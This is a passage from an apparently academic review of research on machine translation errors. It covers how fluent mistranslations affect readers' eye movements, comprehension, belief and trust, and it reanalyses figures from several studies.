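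Colman and colleagues ran no significance tests on the eye data, arguing that a simple comparison of averages would not account for word length, the errors or how far into the book a reader was. Their figures therefore describe only these 20 readers. The averages also mix faulty and correct passages, so they may hide larger delays at particular errors.

The students answered 82.0% of the questions about the plot correctly after reading the machine's chapters and 85.7% after reading the human translator's, a difference that could be due to chance. They also read summaries of the chapters and judged how well these matched what they had read. They rated the match at 81.1% for the machine's chapters and 86.5% for the human translator's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The students may have been less sure of what they had read in the machine's version, or that version may have departed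 further from the plot.

Readers do not always spend longer on a translation with more errors. In a pilot study by Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas (2025), *To MT or not to MT*, eight Dutch readers read a science-fiction story by Kurt Vonnegut, two in the original English, two in a human translation, two in a neural machine translation and two in a post-edited version. Professional reviewers had marked 75 errors in the human translation, 221 in the post-edited version and 528 in the machine translation. Yet readers spent an average of 219 milliseconds per word on the machine translation, compared with 297 on the human translation. Segments with errors took 239 milliseconds per word and those without took 237, and the researchers found no effect of errors in their statistical model.

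In interviews afterwards, both readers of the machine translation said that many phrases made no sense. They tried to work out what the words should have been, laughed at some of the results, and eventually began to skim. Readers of the human translation said they were absorbed in the story, and they looked longest at the passages that had required the most inventive translation. A short look could therefore mean that a reader had given up, and a long one that the reader was enjoying the story. With only two people in each group, any difference may be due to the individual readers. The readers of the machine translation scored highest on the comprehension questions, with 9.5 out of 10 compared with 8.5 for the human translation, even though they had complained that they could not follow the text.

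How a text feels to people and how well they cope with it can also differ when they use software. *Is machine translation a dim technology for its users?* (2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which about 80 speakers of Japanese, German, Spanish and English carried out tasks in Microsoft Word, with menus and messages in English, in the published translation or in unedited machine translation. The version made no significant difference to how many tasks people completed, but it did affect their efficiency and satisfaction. According to Colman and colleagues, people's fixations were longer with a translated interface than with the English one, but equally long for human and machine translation. *What is the impact of raw MT on Japanese users of Word* is a preliminary report on 22 Japanese and 20 English speakers. The Japanese speakers were significantly more satisfied with the published version,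 but completed only slightly more tasks with it, a difference that could be chance.

Nearly all of these experiments used translations from English, which many of the readers knew well, and this may have helped them work out the meaning behind some errors. Google's Dutch translation turned Agatha Christie's phrase about having a good yarn over old times into something like a good ball of wool. A Dutch reader can recover the sense by knowing that "yarn" has two meanings, which is knowledge that readers lack when they have never studied the source language.

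### Mistakes that may leave no trace

People in these experiments see only the translation, so in principle their eye movements can reflect its fluency but not its adequacy. Stymne and colleagues pointed this out in 2012, and Colman and colleagues make the same point about the novel used in their study.

In practice the line is less sharp, because a wrong meaning often produces a sentence that makes no sense in its context, as with the ball of wool. Accuracy errors made up 41.2% of the errors in the Christie translation. Some of these would have puzzled a reader, but others would not. For example, "Come and be refreshed!" became the Dutch for "Come and be renewed!", which is slightly odd but easily passes as an old-fashioned invitation.

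Such errors may well be common, because neural systems favour words that are likely in context, and people read those words fastest. In the example of the man who drinks his coffee with salt, an English reader would probably pass quickly over the mistaken "milk" and pause at the correct "salt". The accurate translation would then take more effort to read, and anyone who used reading time to find errors would flag it instead of the wrong one.

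To test this, a study would need to show people pairs of translations of the same source sentence, one accurate and one equally natural but wrong, without showing them the source. If the wrong sentences took no longer to read, eye movements would not have revealed the error. These studies instead compared errors with correct words elsewhere in the text, or whole machine translations with whole human ones, and most of the errors that held readers' attention were visible in the translation alone.

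The vaccine text contains two errors that come close. In one, the English says that a vaccine does not increase the risk of autism or trigger it, but Google's Lithuanian translation reads "does not increase the risk of autism, or triggers autism", which reverses the second claim. The 14 readers looked at this segment for an average of 2.24 seconds, compared with 1.48 seconds for segments without errors. The extra time may not mean that readers slow down when the meaning is wrong, because the Lithuanian sentence contradicts itself and so gave them a reason to hesitate that did not depend on the English. They may also have looked longer because the claim was alarming.

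The machine translation turned "other childhood vaccines" into "vaccines of other children". The phrase is good Lithuanian with the wrong meaning, and Kasperavičienė and colleagues classed it as a case-ending error. The text had four errors of that type, and readers spent 2.1 to 2.4 seconds on each. This is weak evidence that fluent errors do show up in eye movements. But nobody read a correct version of the same phrase, so the share of that time due to the mistake is unknown. The segments also differed in length, from 8 to 40 characters.

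Three years later, *Is machine translation a dim technology for its users?* separated the two kinds of error more clearly. Thirty Lithuanians, 11 of them professional translators or language editors, read a 371-word recipe from Google Translate, knowing that a machine had translated it. The researchers selected 12 errors and 12 correct stretches of text, each 18 to 20 characters long, which removes the problem of unequal length. Some errors were wrong word endings, and others were errors of accuracy, such as mistranslations and omissions. The correct stretches came from other parts of the recipe, so readers still did not see a mistranslation alongside its correct counterpart. The study mainly compared professionals with ordinary users. The professionals took longer over the whole text, possibly because they read it more critically.

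Slow reading can therefore be a sign that something is wrong with a translation, but quick reading is little evidence that its meaning is right. As a system's errors become more natural, they cause less difficulty for an eye-tracker to record or a reader to feel.

### Why people take ease for truth

A reader who finds a text easy to read may take that ease as a sign that the text is right. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1970s, mostly with trivia. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate 60 plausible statements on a seven-point scale of how certain they were that each was true. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while the ratings of the others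 stayed about the same. Repetition raised the ratings of both true and false statements.

People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the truth effect, or illusory truth. *The Truth About the Truth*, a 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies by Alice Dechêne and colleagues, found that people rated a statement 0.39 standard deviations truer the second time they judged it, and rated repeated statements 0.49 standard deviations truer than new ones. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, these differences are about 0.6 and 0.7 of a point. Effects of that size can change a judgement someone is unsure of, but will rarely make them accept what they firmly disbelieve.

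A common explanation is that a sentence is easier to read the second time, and people mistake this ease for a sign that they already knew it or that it is right. Repetition can also work in other ways, for instance when someone remembers a statement but forgets that they saw it earlier in the same experiment. To test the effect of ease alone, researchers had to vary how easy statements were to read without repeating them.

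In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe a statement when it is easier to read. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that were easy to read and some in colours that were harder. People judged the harder ones true about as often as chance, and the easier ones significantly more often. The colours had no bearing on whether the statements were true, so the experiment is good evidence that ease alone can affect judgement. It does not suggest that the effect is large, since people mostly did not know the towns and had little else to go on.

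Wording can have a similar effect. In *Birds of a Feather Conjoin Flawlessly (?)*, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) asked people how accurately unfamiliar sayings described human behaviour. People rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than the same saying with "unmasks" in place of "reveals", which means the same but doesn't rhyme. The rhyming version's advantage shrank when the researchers warned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content. This experiment is the closest to translation because it compares two wordings of one idea.

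Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer (2009) reviewed many such findings in *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation*. They argue that ease has much the same effects whether it comes from clear print, simple words, familiar phrasing or a well-practised memory. It makes people rate things as truer and more likeable, and feel more confident in their own judgement. If they are right, a natural-sounding translation should seem truer, as a clearly printed sentence does. Their review doesn't calculate an average effect, though.

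*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled 17 experiments and found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts when people solved trick questions. One of the 17 was a 2007 experiment in which Alter, Oppenheimer and two colleagues had reported a benefit, which they attributed to the difficulty making students think more carefully. The pooled result concerns reasoning rather than judgements of truth, but it counts against the hope that clumsy translations make readers more careful in general. A reader who stumbles over one phrase may look hard at that phrase without checking the rest.

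People also rely on ease when they know better. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, had people read false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. People rated a statement as more likely to be true if they had read it before, even if they could name the kilt correctly when asked, because they did not always use what they knew.

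### When ease is a good guide

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Christian Unkelbach (2010) argue that ease is a reliable sign of truth as long as most of the statements people meet are true, because true statements then come up more often than false ones and become more familiar and easier to process. People also seem to learn this connection from experience. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach trained people on statements where the easy ones were mostly false, and afterwards they judged easy statements to be less true.

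Something similar holds for translations. Bayes's rule shows how much the ease of a translation should change a reader's mind:

odds that it is accurate, given that it reads easily = odds beforehand × P(easy | accurate) / P(easy | inaccurate)

The last fraction is the share of accurate translations that read easily divided by the share of inaccurate ones that do. The table applies the rule to three invented systems. In each, 90% of accurate translations read easily.

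| | Accurate overall | Inaccurate ones that read easily | Accurate, if it reads easily | Accurate, if it reads badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy errors | 80% | 20% | 95% | 33% |
| Smooth errors | 80% | 80% | 82% | 67% |
| Smooth errors, but fewer | 95% | 80% | 96% | 90% |

When a system makes clumsy errors, a reader who believes its easy translations and doubts the others will usually be right. When the errors are smooth, ease raises the chance that a translation is accurate only from 80% to 82%. The system that makes few errors is the best one to use, but 96% of its easy translations are accurate, compared with 95% of all its translations. Its errors mostly read as easily as its accurate translations, so judging by ease does little to help the reader find them.

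Readers who got used to older systems learned that bad translations read badly, so they may trust a translation too much when it is easy to read. Unkelbach's experiments suggest that people could unlearn this if they found out which fluent translations were wrong, but in ordinary use they seldom find out.

### From trivia to translation

Applying the psychology to translation is an inference, because the psychologists asked people whether they believed statements that were not translations. The eye-tracking researchers studied translations, measuring reading effort and asking about comprehension, satisfaction or enjoyment, but did not ask whether readers believed the translation matched the source.

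Readers of translations also make a different judgement from participants in trivia experiments. The participants judge whether a claim is true, whereas someone reading a translation usually wants to know whether it says what the original said, even if the original is false. Ease might affect the judgement of a translation less, because readers could attribute the ease to the machine's good English or Dutch instead of its knowledge of the source, much as rhyme influenced readers of sayings less once someone had warned them about it. But ease might also affect it more, because the trivia effects are usually found where people lack better evidence, and a reader who does not know the source language has even less to go on than someone guessing whether Osorno is in Chile.

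The size of the effect is also unknown. The estimates of 0.39 and 0.49 come from experiments on repetition, and most people read a translated message only once. The rhyme and colour experiments do not involve repetition, but they change only how a sentence sounds or looks. A fluent mistranslation also changes the meaning, and a reader can reject it as implausible however well it reads. A test would have to measure reading ease and believability for the same sentences and the same readers, with accuracy held constant. Until that is done, believability ratings are more direct evidence than reading times or trivia experiments.

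## Which wrong translations readers accept

In the 2021 study that produced the Sputnik translations, Martindale and colleagues showed people translations without the source, asked how much they believed each one, and then checked whether the meaning was right. This is the most direct way to find out which mistranslations people believe. The 63 raters were salaried professional translators who spent about two minutes on each item.

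The raters scored 1,976 segments from 28 TED talks, translated into English from Arabic, Farsi and Korean by three of the neural systems from the 2019 count of fluent errors. Martindale and colleagues chose the versions trained only on general text because they seemed likely, based on that count, to mislead most often. So a typical system would probably mislead readers less.

### What makes a translation believable

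The table gives the correlations between the three scores, where 1 would mean that two scores rise and fall in perfect step.

| Scores compared | Arabic | Farsi | Korean | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency and believability | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Believability and adequacy | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Fluency and adequacy | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Believability followed fluency very closely. It was also a slightly better guide to adequacy than fluency was, but mainly in Arabic; the advantage in Farsi was only 0.01. Martindale and colleagues suggest that an accurate translation can fit its context well enough for readers to believe it even when the English is clumsy.

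The 0.94 figure probably overstates how much fluency alone affects belief. The same person gave both marks for a passage before moving on to the next, so one mark may have influenced the other. The raters also knew the source languages well, and may sometimes have guessed which Korean or Arabic expression had produced an odd phrase.

Raters believed 93% of the fluent segments and 10% of the others. In the exceptions, they seem to have given more weight to the sense of a sentence than to its grammar. They did not believe "the only natural thing is that my son is the vending machine" or "if you want a long time, I'm actually doing something about it", although neither has a grammatical mistake. They did believe "three days later, this disappeared, and a week later, there was no complaints", which has a grammatical mistake and the wrong meaning. Raters believed disfluent segments most often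 in the Arabic set, at 18%.

Martindale and colleagues took these examples from an informal look at a random sample, so the examples illustrate how raters judged but do not establish which features matter most.

### One believable segment in five

Across the three languages, 53.7% of the segments counted as believable and 52.0% as adequate. Martindale and colleagues also give a figure of 22.2% for segments that were believable but inadequate. In their table, this could be a share of all segments, but in the text they treat it as a share of the inadequate ones. If it is a share of all segments, about 46% of the inadequate ones were believable, rather than 22.2%.

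The published overall figure of 22.2% is a share of the inadequate segments. The figures by language are 25.9% for Arabic, 19.4% for Farsi and 21.8% for Korean. Every language had the same 1,976 segments, so if these were shares of all segments, the overall figure would be their simple average, 22.4%. Weighting them by the number of inadequate segments in each language gives 22.2%.

Inadequate segments made up 48.0% of the total, and 22.2% of 48.0 is 10.7. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

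| Out of 100 segments | Adequate | Inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 43.0 | 10.7 | 53.7 |
| Not believable | 9.0 | 37.3 | 46.3 |
| Total | 52.0 | 48.0 | 100 |

Raters believed 53.7 of every 100 segments, and about one in five of those (10.7) were inadequate. About one in five of the 46.3 segments they did not believe (9.0) were adequate. Their belief was a useful guide to adequacy, matching the label for 80 of every 100 segments.

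Believing a translation can be less risky even in a language where people accept a larger share of the errors. Raters accepted the largest share of inadequate segments in Arabic, but only 17% of the believable Arabic segments were inadequate, compared with 25% of the Korean ones. The Arabic set had fewer inadequate segments overall.

All these numbers depend on adequacy labels that are relative to the raters' own averages. The Korean system was weak, with a BLEU score of 11.6, so some of its above-average translations may still have been wrong. The Arabic system scored 26.6, so some of its below-average translations may have had only a small flaw. The one-in-five figure therefore describes how these raters' judgements of believability and adequacy overlapped, but it doesn't mean that one believable translation in five contains a serious mistake.

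### Errors that cause the reader no trouble

A mark for a whole segment doesn't show which words misled the reader. In her 2020 study, the source of the "mummy's ghost" example, Popović worked at the level of words. She used 222 English film and product reviews that Google, Bing and Amazon had translated into Croatian and Serbian, about 19,800 words in translation. The annotators were computational linguistics researchers and students who were native speakers of the target language and knew English well.

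On the first reading, without the English, annotators marked anything they could not understand as a major problem and anything understandable but badly written as a minor one. When they later compared the translation with the English, they found 1,963 words with major errors of meaning. They had reacted to those words on first reading as follows:

| Reaction on first reading | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
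| No problem | 588 | 30% |
| Minor problem | 490 | 25% |
| Major problem | 885 | 45% |

More than half of the serious errors passed as understandable, and 30% caused no difficulty at all. In one review, "Extremely uncomfortable" became the Serbo-Croatian for "extremely awkward". Another reviewer wrote of some clothing, "they fit easily under my snow pants and they don't show through". In translation, the clothes agreed easily under the snow pants and did not pass through them. Annotators accepted part of this sentence and had only slight doubts about the rest, although shoppers could no longer learn from it that the clothes don't show.

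Conversely, words that readers could not understand were often translated correctly. Before seeing the English, annotators marked 1,887 words as impossible to understand. When they saw it, they found that 660 of these were correct and another 342 had only a minor error, so 53% had at most a minor error. About a third of the correct words had become confusing because of errors near them. In a complaint about packaging, the system left out a word meaning roughly "which" after "For the kind of shipping". That omission and two other errors made correct words in the rest of the sentence hard to follow.

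The first reading still had some value, because errors were much rarer among the words that caused readers no difficulty. Of about 15,300 such words, 588 (3.8%) had the wrong meaning. Among the words that readers could not follow, 47% had a major error of meaning.

Ambiguity accounted for 24% of the misleading words. In these cases, the system chose a real meaning of the English word, but the wrong one for the context. Other mistranslations made up 6%, word-by-word renderings of phrases 5%, and noun phrases, such as "grill cover", 4.4%. Misspellings in the English, words left in English, and verbs that did not agree with their subject made up 3.8% each. A wrong verb ending can mislead because Croatian and Serbian often leave out the pronoun, so the ending alone may tell the reader who did something.

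None of these error types occurred only in misleading text. Ambiguity caused 27% of the serious errors that annotators could not understand, about the same share as among the errors they accepted. Readers can notice a mistake in one sentence and miss the same kind of mistake in another, depending on whether the wrong meaning makes sense there, so a list of error types cannot identify the misleading sentences.

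Annotators in Popović's study missed about 88% of real omissions until they saw the English source. She gives the share as 71.5%, but her total includes false alarms, the 19.2% of cases in which something seemed to be missing on first reading and the English showed that nothing was. When annotators suspected an omission without seeing the English, they were wrong two times out of three.

Popović examined a larger set of the same kind in 2021, with 3,334 translated segments from ten systems and 15 annotators. This time 33.6% of the words with errors of meaning had been comprehensible on first reading, a figure that seems to include minor errors as well. She also calculated what happened if one person judged comprehension and another judged meaning. The table shows the share of wrong words that had seemed comprehensible, for several types of error:

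| Type of error | Same person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82% | 88% |
| Negation | 32% | 40% |
| Mistranslated word | 29% | 32% |
| Ambiguous word in the wrong sense | 28% | 35% |
| Phrase that needed rewording | 24% | 33% |
| Mistake in the English original | 16% | 23% |
| Word left in English | 11% | 16% |
| Word that does not exist | 4% | 10% |
| All errors | 34% | 45% |

This is the order one would expect if readers can only react to what is on the page. Anyone who knows the language can see an invented word, but there is nothing to see when a word is missing. Errors in negation, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence, went unnoticed about a third of the time. Popović also gives 43% for hallucinations, translations with no connection to the source, but that figure means little because her percentages are consistent with a total of only seven or eight words.

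The shares are higher with two people partly because any two annotators disagree about what they can understand. But using two people is closer to ordinary life in that the person who has to rely on the translation is not the person who could check it.

Both of Popović's studies measure understanding rather than belief, and a reader can understand a claim and reject it. But her method probably also makes readers look too careful, because the annotators knew they were looking for faults and their English may have helped them recognise the expression behind an odd phrase. She suggests repeating the work with people who do not know the source language.

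### What readers understand

Readers can mark a passage as clear and still misunderstand it. Scarton, Specia and colleagues (2018) describe two ways to test understanding. In a comprehension test, people read a machine translation and answer questions about the foreign text. In gap-filling, a cheaper method, researchers remove words from a human translation and ask people to fill the gaps with the help of the machine translation.

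Tests from the era of statistical machine translation already suggested that the number of errors in a translation would not predict how well readers understood it. In *Error profiling for evaluation of machine-translated text* (2012), Weiss and Ahrenberg tested 20 students who knew no Polish. Each student read English translations of two official Polish texts, one from the regional labour office in Krakow and one about employing foreigners, and answered ten questions on each. Online systems had produced two translations of each text, one with more errors than the other. Polish speakers answered every question correctly from the originals, so the questions were fair.

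| Text | Errors in the translation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour office | 13 | 71% |
| Labour office | 15 | 81% |
| Employing foreigners | 37 | 64% |
| Employing foreigners | 44 | 62% |

Readers of the labour-office text did better with the version that had more errors. They answered at least 80% of questions correctly on some passages with five to seven errors, but only 20% on one passage with no errors. The type of error mattered more than the number. Weiss and Ahrenberg judged that seven or eight of the 18 words left in Polish had stopped readers from finding an answer, compared with none of the three wrong word forms. One question was about what happened to the copy of an employer's declaration. The copy stays in the Labour Office, but one system wrote that it "remains in Office work". Only four readers in ten answered correctly with either version of that text.

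In a pilot by Castilho and Guerberof Arenas (2018), *Reading Comprehension of Machine Translation Output*, readers scored higher with neural translations than with statistical ones. Two Spanish and two Chinese speakers took part of an English-language examination in their own languages, with the texts and questions machine-translated, and two English speakers took it in the original. The Spanish and Chinese readers both got 93% of the answers right with neural translations, but 66% and 86% respectively with statistical ones. The English speakers scored 79%, although they were the most satisfied with their texts. Each score for a translation rests on twelve answers from two people, so any lead over the original is almost certainly chance. One reader's two wrong answers are easier to attribute to the translation, because the statistical system had translated two different English answer options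 into the same Spanish words.

The largest of these comparisons with human translation, *Measuring Comprehension and User Perception of Neural Machine Translated Texts* (Macken and Ghyselen, 2018), found a gap between how clear a text seemed and how much readers understood. In the study, 99 people read short Dutch texts that a master's student, Google and DeepL had each translated from English. Readers rated the student's versions about 4.1 out of 5 for clarity and the machines' versions about 3.4. But average scores on the comprehension questions were 3.0 for the student, 2.8 for DeepL and 2.6 for Google, and DeepL scored highest on two of the three texts.

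Readers in that study answered from memory, so the test may have measured memory as much as understanding. Macken and Ghyselen suggest that a text with mistakes takes more effort to read, and that the effort may help people remember it. They could trace only some of the wrong answers to mistranslations.

Macken and Ghyselen's example of a sentence about a roommate's family in Berlin shows how differently readers can react to two errors. Google's translation had the roommate's house "living" in Berlin, and 12 of the 22 people who read it complained about it. DeepL left out the family and wrote only "my housemate", so a reader who took its version at face value would have a plausible sentence about the wrong person. They list both as passages that got in the way of understanding, but don't report how many readers complained about DeepL's version.

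*Govoriš nevronsko* (Bordon, 2022) reports a larger test, in which 120 people answered questions about short web texts translated from English into Slovene by Google Translate and eTranslation, the European Commission's system. Bordon told readers that the Slovene would be somewhat clumsy but not that it was machine-translated. Each of the 24 questions tested a passage that contained an error, and readers answered 59% of them correctly.

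| Error in the passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous word in the wrong sense | 66% |
| Word left in English | 65% |
| Serious error of meaning | 56% |
| Invented word | 49% |

Invented words came last, although they are the errors that Popović's annotators were most likely to notice. A reader who notices an error may still have no way to work out what the original said. The question with the worst results came from instructions for entering a prize draw. Google translated the phrase for submitting an entry as "mednopni vložek", and "mednopni" is not a Slovene word. The same translation turned "Entering the giveaway is easy" into a correct Slovene sentence about entering a lecture, which a quick reader might not question.

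An error's effect depends partly on who is reading. Words left in English did little harm in Slovenia, probably because most of the readers knew English, but words left in Polish were the most damaging errors for students who knew no Polish. Pictures mattered too. Readers answered 70% of the questions correctly when a picture helped to explain the text, 60% when there was only text, and 44% when the picture did not help, although the prize-draw question pulled that last figure down.

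Bordon shared the questionnaire on social media, so the readers were not a random sample. More importantly, nobody read the same passages in a correct translation, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers (41%) were due to the errors and how many to hard questions. In an earlier Dutch experiment by Macken and other researchers, which Bordon summarises, 60% of answers were wrong, but it tested only invented words and noun phrases, sometimes with no sentence around them.

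Comprehension scores also don't distinguish readers who believed a mistranslation from readers who found the passage baffling and guessed. Counting the answers that repeat the machine's mistake would separate the two groups, and multiple-choice questions could easily include that mistake as an option.

### Why the published rates differ

Estimates of how often machine translation misleads range from under 1% to 30%. The lowest comes from Martindale and Carpuat (2018). *Fluency Over Adequacy* found 434 misleading segments out of 43,911, or 0.99%, in the output of the systems in WMT16, the 2016 round of the translation competition. Crowd workers had rated fluency and adequacy for the competition's organisers, and Martindale and Carpuat counted a segment as misleading if its fluency was high and its adequacy low. They do not state the cutoffs they used.

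The four figures use different units, totals and definitions of an error. The last column of the table gives all four as shares of the whole translated text.

| Study | Published rate | Share of what | What counted as misleading | Share of all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martindale and Carpuat, 2018 | 0.99% | all segments | high fluency and low adequacy in crowd workers' ratings | 0.99% of segments |
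| Martindale and colleagues, 2019 | under 2% | all segments | fluent by an automatic score, and about as far from the reference as a random sentence | under 2% of segments |
| Martindale and colleagues, 2021 | 22.2% | inadequate segments | believability above the raters' average, adequacy below it | 10.7% of segments |
| Popović, 2020 | 30% | words with a major error of meaning | no difficulty on first reading | 3.0% of words |

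When the error rates are calculated from the same total, they range from roughly 1% to 11%, rather than from 0.99% to 30%. Much of the remaining difference comes from how an error is defined. The 2019 and 2021 studies used the same Arabic, Farsi and Korean systems on almost the same segments. The automatic rule caught only completely invented translations and flagged fewer than 2% of the segments. The human raters used a method that labels close to half of any batch inadequate, and they put 10.7% in the misleading group.

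Popović counted 3% of words as misleading, but the share of sentences containing a misleading word could be well above 3%. The 588 misleading words came from about 1,500 sentences, so if each had been in a different sentence, 39% of the sentences would have contained one. The true share is lower because misleading words often come in groups.

The systems behind these figures date from 2016 to 2020. Newer ones make fewer errors in the major languages, but the share of errors that readers miss may not have fallen. In the 2026 study of Pali scriptures, the most common major errors were omissions, which Popović's annotators almost never noticed without the source text.

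## What errors do to trust and reliance

Readers can doubt a clumsy translation while reading it, but a fluent mistranslation can damage their trust only if something later exposes the error, such as a second translation or a decision that goes wrong. To learn how errors affect trust, researchers therefore need to ask people about it both when they read a text and after they have had a chance to learn that it was wrong.

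In a 2018 study, Martindale and Carpuat predicted that misleading translations would lower readers' trust more than disfluent ones, but disfluent ones lowered it more. They based the prediction on a 2016 experiment by X. Jessie Yang and two colleagues, in which people tried to pick out a face they had seen earlier while an automatic aid suggested an answer. A wrong suggestion lowered people's trust in the aid much more if they had accepted it than if they had rejected it. Someone who believes a misleading translation has, in effect, accepted a wrong suggestion.

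### One bad translation out of five

The researchers analysed answers from 89 US adults recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. Just over half said they had no familiarity with machine translation. Everyone read five short news passages that seemed to come from one system, but the researchers had chosen them from the output of the systems in WMT16.

For each passage, people read the machine translation and answered a question about it by choosing between two summaries with opposite meanings. They rated their trust in that translation, and their trust in the system based on everything they had seen so far. After seeing a human translation of the same passage, they said whether it had changed their opinion of the machine translation and rated their trust in the system again.

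The first three translations and the fifth were good and the same for everyone. For the fourth, the groups saw different translations of the same passage: one good, one disfluent and one misleading. In the misleading group, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the machine translation and dropped people who answered otherwise, so everyone left in that group had taken in the wrong meaning before the human version appeared.

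| Group | People | Change in trust in the system after the fourth translation | Compared with | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation (control) | 29 | a rise | | |
| Disfluent translation | 32 | −1.19 (from 3.50 to 2.31) | the group's own earlier ratings | under 0.001 |
| Misleading translation | 28 | −0.21 | the control group | 0.18 |

The disfluent translation caused a statistically significant drop in trust at the usual p-value cutoff of 0.05, but the misleading one did not. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Trust recovered immediately, and after the fifth translation the disfluent group trusted the system as much as it had before the bad one.

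The human translation had just as little effect on people's trust in the misleading passage itself, which averaged 3.00 before they saw the human version and 3.11 afterwards. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.85).

Trust in the system also fell in all three groups after the third translation, which annotators had rated as fluent and accurate. Martindale and Carpuat suspect that people had trouble understanding it. They left this result out when they concluded that good translations raise trust, but it suggests that people trusted the system less whenever a passage was hard to follow.

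### How far the 2018 result goes

The disfluent passage was very hard to follow. Half of the people who had answered all the other questions correctly got this one wrong, as they would by guessing between its two answers. The researchers had to ignore the question for that group to keep enough people. Annotators had also given the passage fairly low marks for adequacy, though higher than for fluency. The experiment therefore compared a passage that people could barely understand with a clear passage that was wrong. It is not surprising that the first reduced trust more, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary clumsy wording, such as a wrong verb ending in an otherwise clear sentence.

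Each kind of error also appeared in only one passage. The reactions of 32 people to the same bad translation give a fair idea of how readers respond to that translation, but another disfluent passage might have bothered them less, and another misleading one more. For example, a mistranslation that turned a rescue into an attack would be hard to overlook once readers saw the human version. Martindale and Carpuat call their experiment a pilot and recommend using several examples of each error.

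The experiment also did not test whether people understood the correction. People in the misleading group may have skimmed the human translation, or taken it for a better-worded version of the same story, and never noticed that the meaning had changed. In that case, their trust held steady because they had not discovered the error, and the experiment did not test its prediction about discovered errors. Martindale and Carpuat suggest asking the comprehension question again after the human version, which would separate people who noticed the contradiction and forgave it from people who missed it.

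Before the experiment, 57% of the misleading group had a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31% of the disfluent group and 34% of the control group. People who already like a technology may be slower to lower their rating of it.

The evidence that trust fell after the disfluent passage is probably at least as strong as the p-value suggests, despite a flaw in the statistics. The researchers measured the same 32 people before and after the passage, but the published test has 62 degrees of freedom, the figure for two separate groups of 32. The figure for 32 people who each gave ratings twice would be 31. The calculation apparently treated the before and after ratings as if they came from different people. That usually makes a real change harder to detect, because it ignores that people who give high ratings before the passage tend to give high ratings after it.

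The more serious mistake is to read the misleading group's result as a sign that misleading translations do not harm trust. If the control group's changes in trust varied as widely as the misleading group's, the published test implies that trust in the control group rose by about 0.3 points, so the misleading group ended up about 0.5 points lower by comparison. With groups this small, the margin of error on that gap is about 0.8 points either way, so the misleading passage may have lowered trust by as much as 1.3 points or not at all.

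On the same assumption, the disfluent passage lowered trust by about one point more than the misleading one, and the gap is probably not due to chance. The 2018 data therefore support only the narrow conclusion that one nearly unreadable passage reduced trust in a system more than one readable but wrong passage did, among people who may not have noticed that it was wrong.

No one appears to have repeated the 2018 pilot with more passages and more readers, although researchers still cite it. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, worked with 26 intelligence analysts but measured accuracy and confidence instead of trust in the system. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, had 306 people rate their trust in a translation system but never told them about an error. The museum experiment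 by Xiao and colleagues builds directly on the pilot and is the closest thing to a retest. Unlike in the pilot, people who believed a wrong translation could make a wrong decision and hear about it.

### Mistranslations with a cost

Visitors in Xiao and colleagues' study chose pictures to match four translated messages and learned after each choice whether it was right. The first and last translations were correct. The second and third each contained an error, and the researchers randomly assigned each visitor to see one of three kinds: fluency errors, harmless adequacy errors, which did not affect the choice of picture, or misleading adequacy errors, which pointed to the wrong picture.

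The researchers wrote the Spanish messages and had language models translate them, sometimes after misspelling or deleting Spanish words to cause errors. Crowd workers then checked that the errors and pictures worked as intended. The table shows most of the faulty translations alongside what the Spanish means.

| Kind of error | Meaning of the Spanish | English that visitors saw |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | I touched the white speakers hanging from the tree. | I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol. |
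| Fluency | I looked at the children's books in the library room. | I looked at the children's bros in the library room. |
| Fluency | I wrote my thoughts about the book on a sticky note. | I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book. |
| Harmless adequacy | I went up to the third floor. | Take it to the third floor. |
| Harmless adequacy | I listened to the babbling of a little baby girl. | I listened to the babbles of a little baby. |
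| Costly adequacy | I saw a story come to life. | I saw history come to life. |
| Harmless or costly | There were several small screens. | There were several girls in glasses. |

The best feature of the design is that visitors in both adequacy groups could see two of the same mistranslations, with only the consequence of believing them changed. The last row shows one of these, the sentence about girls in glasses. In the harmless version, the right picture was a globe of screens showing women in glasses, so a visitor who believed the English would still choose it. In the harmful version, the right picture was a set of framed screens on a wall, and the wrong one showed an audience watching a girl in glasses on a big screen. The other mistranslation was the message about stepping on letters and signs, described earlier.

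The line between fluency and adequacy errors is much less clear. "Bros" and "aol" make a sentence look odd, but they also remove the word for what the speaker saw. "I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book" is grammatical but has the wrong meaning, so it is closer to a misleading translation than to a disfluent one. One of the harmless adequacy errors, the babbling baby, is hardly an error. Comparing the fluency group with the others therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fluency.

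### What visitors noticed

Xiao and colleagues compared how visitors with different self-reported levels of Spanish marked the translations (correct, unclear or problematic) and which pictures they chose.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Errors they marked lower than correct translations | Choice of picture after costly errors |
|---|---|---|---|
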